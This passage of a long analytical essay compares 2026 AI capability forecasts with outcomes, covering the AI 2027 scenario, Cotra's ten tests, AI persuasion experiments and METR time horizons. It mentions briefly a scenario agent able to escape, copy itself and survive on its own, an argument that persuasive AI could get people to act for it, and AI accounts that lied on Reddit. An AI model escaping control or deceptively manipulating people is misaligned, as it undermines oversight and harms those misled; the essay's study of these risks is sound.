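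The evidence for that pattern is limited. The tracker classes only three of its 53 predictions as ahead and four as behind. Its conclusion also depends on which passage of the scenario one compares with Mythos. In the scenario, Agent-1 is a good hacker in late 2025 and Agent-2 is a nearly world-class one in February 2027. The *AI 2027 Update* (2026) from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timeline, compares the Mythos findings with the Agent-1 passage, which would make them slightly late. FutureSearch thought Mythos fell short of Agent-2's ability to escape, copy itself and survive on its own.

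Later evidence makes it more likely that hacking did come early. OpenAI's Astra, rated Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, resembles Agent-2 more than Agent-1, and it arrived five months before the scenario's date. The order is unchanged, since AI 2027 already put hacking a month ahead of superhuman coding, but the gap has grown. In August its authors calculated that, at 75% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would come in mid-2027.

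Advanced hacking ability may have arrived before the research speed-up, which would mean AI 2027 got the order wrong. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster a year before it nearly matches the best hackers. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling programmers' speed at AI companies, but research as a whole speeds up by less than coding does, because experiments also need computing power. It is unclear whether the overall speed-up had passed 50% by the time Astra appeared, because research speed-up, unlike a browser break-in, has to be inferred from surveys and a few trials. If hacking did come first, a safety team that relied on the scenario's order might have started work on cyber defences too late, and it would be hard to show afterwards that the order was wrong.

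Early accuracy is also weak evidence for the scenario's most important claim, that progress will become explosive once AI automates coding. Second Thoughts argues that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower, more complicated change make fairly similar predictions until AI is much stronger. Lifland replied that useful evidence should appear before then, but agreed that it would need careful interpretation.

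### Cotra's ten tests

Cotra's forecasts avoid some of these problems because each test can be judged separately. In January 2026 she estimated the chance that AI would be able to pass each of ten tests by 31 December. She gave about 80% for each of the five easier tests and about 20% for each of the five harder ones, so she expected AI to be capable of about four of the first group and one of the second. She scored all ten as of 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

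| Domain | Easier test (80%) | Verdict | Harder test (20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*, a new card game | Not done |
| Event planning | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
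| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute video with at least two characters | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure lasting ten hours, or an excellent visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous, but done "in spirit" |

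The easier mathematics test is the most clear-cut, since several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. For the harder one, AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions by August, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. The hundreds of AI solutions that OpenAI released in October leave little doubt that AI can do the mathematics. The remaining dispute is about the writing and whether "from scratch" means AI must also choose the problem.

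Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after several months of play. In June, Anthropic's newer Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is close to a ten-year-old's time. She is mainly interested in games because they can show whether AI learns from experience, but finishing one doesn't prove that it does. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little sign of learning when AI repeatedly played the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers*.

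Results on the harder game test have improved since August. Cotra relied on *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which reported that an agent with a setup built for *Slay the Spire 2* won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 runs two levels higher. By 1 December, general-purpose models were winning up to 35% of runs at the highest difficulty, according to *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026). That paper's own system won 62–77% without searching ahead, but it had trained on billions of decisions in the game, which Cotra's rules forbid.

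How close 35% is to passing depends on the human standard. Players of all levels who upload their runs win 11–20% at that difficulty, while the newsletter Bayjinger conservatively estimates that strong players win 60% or more. Cotra's standard also changed: in January, Planned Obsolescence specified "a top player" and gave the AI some practice time, but the August version specified a top player with 50 hours' experience. Such a player would presumably win less often than a veteran, so AI may be closer to passing the test than the 60% figure suggests.

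Event planning has changed less. Cotra thought AI had every component skill for the birthday party, but she couldn't find a case of it organising one from start to finish. It might be possible with more setup and expense than a child's party is worth. She was much surer that AI hadn't planned a wedding, since AI-planned weddings have an obvious market and she would have expected to hear of one. In December, Konsel-Taylor (2026) wrote in *AI can plan your dream event* that agents could book a venue but still couldn't reliably tell fact from fiction. This is an opinion piece by someone who has handled events for clients, so it is only weak evidence that AI has not yet passed the wedding test.

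For video, Cotra found startups advertising almost exactly what the easier test required, but their best examples were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. She expected AI to pass that test by the end of the year. In game design, she found visual novels on sale whose makers said AI had created nearly everything, though she suspected that people had done more than write one paragraph. Such games may seem better at first than they are. In a note published by METR (2026), a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recreate the original *Slay the Spire* and at first found the result mostly playable. Months later, the researcher found further faults that an experienced player would be more likely to notice.

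### What the ten tests say about direction

Cotra judged mathematics to be well ahead of her forecast, games and game design a bit ahead, and event planning and video roughly on track. Overall, she felt AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

A rough count gives a similar figure. Cotra expected about five passes by the end of the year. By 13 August, 60% of the forecast period had gone, so evenly spaced passes would have come to three. AI had four, counting the visual novel and the mathematics paper, which is a third more than expected. This figure depends on disputed verdicts, since AI would be exactly on schedule without the mathematics paper and two-thirds ahead if the birthday party also counted.

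The forecast suits a study of direction because Cotra gave every domain the same pair of probabilities. If she had misjudged only the shared pace, all five domains should have moved faster than she forecast. Instead, AI had arguably passed both tests in mathematics and neither in event planning or video. Her probabilities also imply an order, with a birthday party much more likely than a publishable mathematics paper. If we count the four passes as done and the other six tests as not done, there are 12 pairs of tests from different domains in which only one test was done and Cotra had given the two different probabilities. She ranked ten of these pairs correctly. Both mistakes involve the mathematics paper, which came before the party and the short video. Forecasters in 2016 had also expected mathematics to come later than it did.

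The order of the domains partly fits the verifiability rule. Proofs and game results are easy to check, while a wedding takes months to plan and happens once. The visual novel fits less well because its quality is hard to check, but Cotra set a very low standard for it.

Ten tests are too few to show that the domains progressed at different speeds. Suppose Cotra's probabilities were exactly right, the domains were independent, and any AI that passed a harder test could also pass the easier one. Each domain would then have a 20% chance of having both its tests passed by the end of the year, and there would be a 67% chance of this happening in at least one of the five. A single domain would therefore be likely to run ahead even if her forecasts were perfect. The argument that mathematics is special relies on the earlier surveys as well as on her tests.

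The gap between the two thresholds also varies by domain, which makes some verdicts harder to compare. The video thresholds, a coherent four-minute scene and a ten-minute film, are much closer together than planning a birthday party and planning a wedding. Cotra thinks she set the video thresholds too close, because making the scene may be most of the work of making the film. If AI learns to do one, it may soon do both, and video would move from last place to level with mathematics even though it had progressed no faster than game design.

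Cotra also delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable rated the birthday party as probably done but not publicised, while Sol did not. Fable also counted the short video as done until Cotra asked for specific examples. Using AI to search for evidence is sensible when the evidence is scattered across shops and social media, but a model that accepts a company's advertising too readily will make progress look faster than it is. Cotra made the final judgments herself, and readers can check the examples she gives.

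The choice of tests probably also makes progress look faster than it is. Cotra picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she notes that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. For this reason she didn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones, such as the near-total automation of AI research, which she had given a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. On the other hand, people whose views she respects told her in January that her forecasts were already somewhat too optimistic about AI's progress.

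## Persuasion: when it was expected and what has been measured

Several people who worried about AI had expected persuasion to be one of the first dangerous capabilities, yet none of Cotra's ten tests involved changing anyone's mind. Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that its early arrival would matter for alignment partly because an AI that can't yet act in the world on its own could convince people to act for it.

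### Why forecasters expected it early

Five years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2020) speculated in *Persuasion Tools* about software that improves propaganda and advertising. He argued that persuading people doesn't require general intelligence and that weak versions of the tools already existed. Language models were improving faster than the rest of AI, and they made it easy to measure traits such as a user's ideology, so developers could train systems to change them. A system that talks to millions of people can also learn from all of them, whereas earlier propagandists relied on slow and noisy feedback. But he expected gradual progress, with defences improving too, and gave only a 5% chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment as people usually understand it.

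His scenario *What 2026 looks like* (2021) added dates. In its version of 2024, political campaigns train models to push people towards chosen opinions, using polls as feedback. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. AI assistants that do serious economic work arrive only in 2026. The scenario therefore implies that effective propaganda arrives about two years before effective assistants.

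Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, made the most detailed case in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours, and a developer can ask people straight afterwards what they think, so an AI can learn from a huge number of attempts without planning over months. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour. The AI could also start by imitating skilled humans.

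Barnes also gave reasons to doubt that persuasion would come early. People evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so few easy tricks may remain, and what someone says right after a conversation is a poor guide to what they will believe or do later. She counted an AI as "highly competent" at persuasion if half of the people who talked to it, having been warned that it might lie and fake videos, still trusted it above other sources for the next few days. She gave this a 15% chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI could do long-term strategic planning. She gave 30% to each of two weaker versions: a companion as influential as an opinionated partner, and an assistant that people allow to filter their news.

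Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more confident. In an October 2023 post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he expected AI to achieve superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He gave no date, test or reason. In 2025, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

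### Matching ordinary people

The easiest threshold is persuading as well as an average person in one exchange. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that Anthropic found its Claude 3 model roughly as persuasive as people in 2024. A meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 also found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and AI on average. But Tadepalli points out that the results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

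Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion in conversation by having 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, sometimes giving the opponent personal information about them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a 64.4% success rate with this information, and that it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a human who lacked it. Both figures express the same result, because 64.4% is odds of 1.81 to 1, or 81% better than even. The 64.4% is the share of untied comparisons in which GPT-4 persuaded more than the human did, not the share of opponents it converted.

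Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were rewarded for success. In live chats, Claude or a person tried to steer about 1,200 quiz-takers towards right or wrong answers. The quiz-takers went along with Claude about 68% of the time and with the humans about 60%. Few people care much about a quiz answer, so this was easier than changing a political opinion. Still, by 2025 AI had at least matched ordinary persuaders in a single conversation.

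### Debaters and canvassers

Beating skilled persuaders is a higher threshold. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI could do it, using 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how many more points AI moved it.

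| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

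The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the apparent improvement was small and could be due to chance. No individual human's estimated persuasiveness exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of humans.

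AI therefore passed this threshold by May 2026, and probably around the end of 2025, when the debaters first competed. It may have been capable of this earlier, because one of the models was ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. But the result covers only text conversations between strangers, with paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might a friend or doctor the listener already trusts.

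The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give any of the bonus to the charity. Canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Linch objects that people may decide differently when donating more than a fraction of a pound.

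### Facts, speed and training

The AI's advantage came largely from writing more and responding faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The researchers think the extra words persuaded people because they contained more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. This part of the explanation is less certain, because the researchers restricted length and speed together and did not vary the number of facts separately. Slower, shorter messages may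 also have given people more chance to think of objections.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment, begun in August 2025, in which all four chatbots moved opinion on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, enough for perhaps 150 words, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614, so the experiment can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of presenting more argument.

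Whether to count speed as part of persuasive skill depends on the purpose of the forecast. When the AI had to write like a coached debater, it argued no better than one. But a campaign using AI would have no reason to slow it down, so the result without that restriction is the relevant one for safety.

Training and instructions also seem to matter more than the size of the model. In an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* gives the number of participants as 76,977. Additional training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Making models larger or giving them personal data helped less. The most effective instruction was to supply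 information, so the 2026 experiments on attitudes used it.

A developer could make an existing model much more persuasive without building a more capable one, or leave the ability undeveloped for years, which complicates any forecast based on general AI progress. The methods that made models more persuasive in 2025 also tended to make them less accurate. In 2026, participants could barely tell which partners were making things up, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

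People may also be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Warning people that they are talking to an AI might therefore not protect them from being persuaded.

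### Months after the conversation

According to *Talk2AI* (2026), which presents a dataset of repeated conversations, studies often measure opinions only once, just after a single exchange. One exception is a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%. Linch notes that the reduction lasted two months, although the study had no human persuaders for comparison.

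Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, and in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, they had 2,782 people from the first three experiments rate the same positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original one.

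One conversation with an AI can therefore change beliefs for months, but only slightly. This weakens the argument from easily collected feedback. A developer who trains a model on what people say immediately afterwards is rewarding the initial 12.9-point effect, most of which disappears. Training on the remaining 1.9 points would mean waiting months to learn whether each attempt worked. Repeated conversations might sustain or add to the effect, as Barnes expected of companions and assistants, but these experiments didn't test that.

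### Persuasion outside experiments

To persuade large numbers of people, an AI also has to get them to listen. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. If the AI moved those 73 people by 12.9 points, the average opinion among all 8,000 would shift by about 0.12 points. If those 73 people were still moved by 1.9 points after ten months, the average shift would be about 0.02 points. The real figure depends on how people receive the invitation, but a campaign would probably gain more by reaching more people than by using a more persuasive model.

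Tadepalli finds no evidence that AI persuades people in the real world as strongly as it does in experiments. In a study of voters before recent American, Canadian and Polish elections, AI had several times the effect of typical political advertisements, but researchers had arranged the conversations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that people may be harder to influence in the real world than in a study.

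The best evidence from an ordinary setting comes from a study in which researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Many people considered the study unethical. According to Linch, the AI accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of human users. The posts included lies, with one account posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. This suggests that experiments with honest AI may understate what a dishonest user could achieve. But unlike most voters, people on that forum have asked to hear opposing arguments.

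Kokotajlo has mostly given up his forecast of widespread propaganda. In an interview, he accepted that he was "probably just wrong", though he thought the effect could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he had predicted (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). The people who run networks of fake accounts would know how large the effect is, but they don't publish their results. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists the predicted rise in propaganda among the errors in his earlier scenario.

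His explanations are mostly about people. He now doubts his earlier explanation that governments, companies and campaigns had just been slower to use the technology than he feared. He also suggests that technology companies lost interest in steering political debate. The one technical obstacle he names is that it is hard to measure whether a particular user's views have changed, which a company would need to do to train a model to change them. In 2020 he had expected this to be easy.

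### How AI developers treat the risk

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk until April 2025. Under its first Preparedness Framework, a model reached Critical, the highest level, if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interests. OpenAI's tests did not directly measure this ability. In one, raters compared GPT-4o's arguments with arguments from the same Reddit forum and placed GPT-4o's at about the 78th percentile, according to Linch, well below the later result from live discussions.

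The revised framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Persuasion fits the new criteria badly because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a change in public opinion usually builds up slowly and has many possible causes.

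The decision left the AI Digest's question about persuasion unscored. It came six months before the start of the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters, so it wasn't based on evidence that models were poor persuaders.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, with a danger threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic also examines harmful manipulation, but its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 was inconclusive.

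The word "manipulation" excludes some of what the experiments measured. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment through deception. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, quoted by the University of Birmingham, gives better eating habits as an example of a change people might welcome. A developer therefore can't set a threshold from the size of the effect alone. But a list of 37 claims, some of them false, is hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation when listeners can't tell which are true.

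### Whether persuasion came first

There is a good case that Altman's forecast was right. By about the end of 2025, AI was better than world-champion debaters at changing people's opinions, but it still could not organise a wedding or match people at many other kinds of work. OpenAI did not rate a model Critical for hacking until September 2026. The experiments may understate how persuasive AI can be, because most developers have not tried to make their models as persuasive as possible and researchers can't ethically test every kind of lie.

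The evidence against the early forecasts comes from outside experiments. AI assistants now do valuable work, roughly when Kokotajlo's scenario predicted, but the propaganda it predicted for two years earlier is still hard to find. On present evidence, the scenario got the order wrong. AI has also broken into a real browser and proved research-level theorems, but nobody has shown that it has swung an election or caused a lasting change in public opinion. If "superhuman persuasion" means influence on that scale, several other capabilities arrived first.

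People who accept the same facts can still disagree about Altman's forecast because they define persuasion differently. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI is more persuasive than experts in text. Linch, who includes diplomacy, building relationships and mass movements in the definition, puts AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. "Superhuman at general intelligence" is no easier to define. Altman's remark is too vague to score, although its plainest reading, about skill in conversation, looks correct. Kokotajlo's scenario was specific enough to be proved wrong. Barnes defined her thresholds more carefully than Altman or Kokotajlo did, but none of these experiments tested whether people who had been warned about an AI's lies would still trust it days later.

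## Autonomy and research skill

Many forecasts start from the ability to plan over long periods, which Barnes compared with persuasion. They assume that AI will first work alone for long stretches, then do research, and then speed up its own development. *AI 2027* follows a more detailed version of this sequence. A developer who relies on this sequence may assume that AI can't speed up AI development much until it can run research projects by itself, and so may put off safeguards.

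### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used measure of autonomy is METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

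METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where P is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, P is 50%. Setting P to 80% gives *t* = *h* / 4^(1/*k*). If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, but if *k* is 0.5, it is only seven and a half minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how much work someone could safely leave to them.

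Despite its name, a horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can keep working alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

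The people METR pays also know nothing about the project beforehand. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks the times it records are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job.

### Different horizons, similar growth

In the 2025 paper, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. When METR updated its measurements in November 2026, the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

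METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other domains, it found similar exponential trends but different time horizons. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

If the growth rates are similar, the order of domains should be easier to forecast than the dates. A domain whose horizon is 100 times shorter than another's is 6.6 doublings behind. That lag is about two years at a doubling time of 3.6 months and nearly four years at seven months, but the order is the same. Even if the rates differed somewhat, the order would take a long time to change. If the leading domain's horizon doubled every four months and the other's every three, closing a hundredfold gap would take more than six years.

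This reasoning applies only to work that has a measurable horizon. A computer can score METR's original tasks against clear criteria. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the November update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new tests of AI produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single result on each task doesn't show how fast AI is improving at judgment. Its judgment could be several years behind its performance on measurable tasks but improving at the same rate, or it could be improving more slowly.

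### Forecasts of the horizon

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict the longest 80% horizon METR would report that year. Cotra had forecast the 50% horizon in January and revised her guess in March.

| Forecaster | Measure | Forecast for 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (median) | 80% horizon | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
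| Superforecasters (median) | 80% horizon | 3.5 hours | Same |
| Public (median) | 80% horizon | 3 hours | Same |
| Cotra, January | 50% horizon | 24 hours | About a work week by November |
| Cotra, March | 50% horizon | Over 100 hours | Same |

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, an increase almost as large as the panel expected for the rest of the year.

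The panel's short-term forecast closely matches the old trend. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, a seven-month doubling time gives about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is the panel's median forecast. A four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours. The panel therefore seems to have misjudged the pace of growth, and better information on recent growth could have reduced that error.

The experts' long-term forecast is harder to explain. They gave an even chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters' date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. For the experts' date to be right, the horizon would have to double only about once every three years after reaching 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. If it had continued to double every 3.6 months after Mythos, it would have reached eight hours around October 2026, or in early 2027 at the old rate. METR has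 found that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so the experts' date is probably about three years too late.

Cotra's January forecast accounted for uncertainty about growth. The longest 50% horizon at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes. A year of growth from there gives about 16 hours if horizons double every seven months and 39 hours if they double every four. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. If "about a work week" is GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon, the longest horizon was at the top of her range by autumn.

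Cotra had already abandoned her January forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Her new guess of over 100 hours may be slightly too high. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon in early September, doubling every 3.6 months would give about 85 hours by the end of December. But she was guessing at AI's true horizon on tasks like those in METR's old suite. METR might not be able to measure that horizon, so it may be impossible to tell whether her guess was too high.

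### Measuring tasks that take days

A long horizon is hard to estimate because it depends on a few tasks. METR's January 2026 update had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The other times were estimates. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra found a count of tasks more convincing than the headline number. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

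Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with those errors included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large would move the date of a milestone by only about four months. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the measured one.

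Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast that extended the trend from the two-to-30-minute range should have been too high once AI passed 30 minutes. But the doubling time got shorter after that, which suggests that the underlying progress sped up.

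For tasks that take weeks, the measure may stop making sense. METR wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are partly like this. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failed test, but a team can divide up a month's work and almost has to divide up a year's. If AI managers could divide projects well enough, AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months.

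In a later example from mathematics, Axiom announced on 26 October 2026 a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days. A long proof is unusually easy to divide, because each part has an exact statement and a computer can check whether it is finished.

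### Real work inside AI companies

AI performs much worse on ordinary work in AI companies than its time horizons suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data from OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from other benchmarks gives leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon on Google's (about nine minutes).

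The comparison exaggerates the gap if some internal tasks are impossible or badly specified, as Naam discusses. Suppose a model fails 15% of tasks regardless of their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must then succeed on 94% of the others. For the invented model with a two-hour horizon and a *k* of 1, this cuts the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to seven and a half, even though the model hasn't become any worse. Such tasks could explain a fourfold gap in this example, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Naam's starting figure is also extrapolated, not measured by METR.

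OpenAI published much of the internal data in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. This failure rate doesn't fit the verifiability rule well, because code is usually easy to test.

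Agents sometimes need human help to complete a task. Fortune (2026) reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These results are consistent with METR's trend, since METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most real work. A forecast that "AI will do week-long tasks by the end of 2026" was right for well-specified software tasks but wrong for most of what employees do in a week.

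### Research in mathematics

Research involves choosing a question, finding a promising approach, carrying it out, judging whether the result is good enough, and explaining it. AI has progressed at very different rates on these tasks. Mathematics shows how far it can get when a computer does much of the judging.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The proof solved a Millennium Prize problem. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the first deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Scott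 Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three computer scientists verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

In the second case, AI supplied the creative step and people did the explaining, roughly the reverse of what Frey and Osborne's ranking implied. The first case is less clear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people helped choose the approach and the agents mainly carried it out.

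Both problems were well known long before AI solved them, so neither result is evidence that AI can choose a worthwhile question. That skill matters less in mathematics than in younger fields, because mathematics has many open problems that people already agree are important.

### Research on AI

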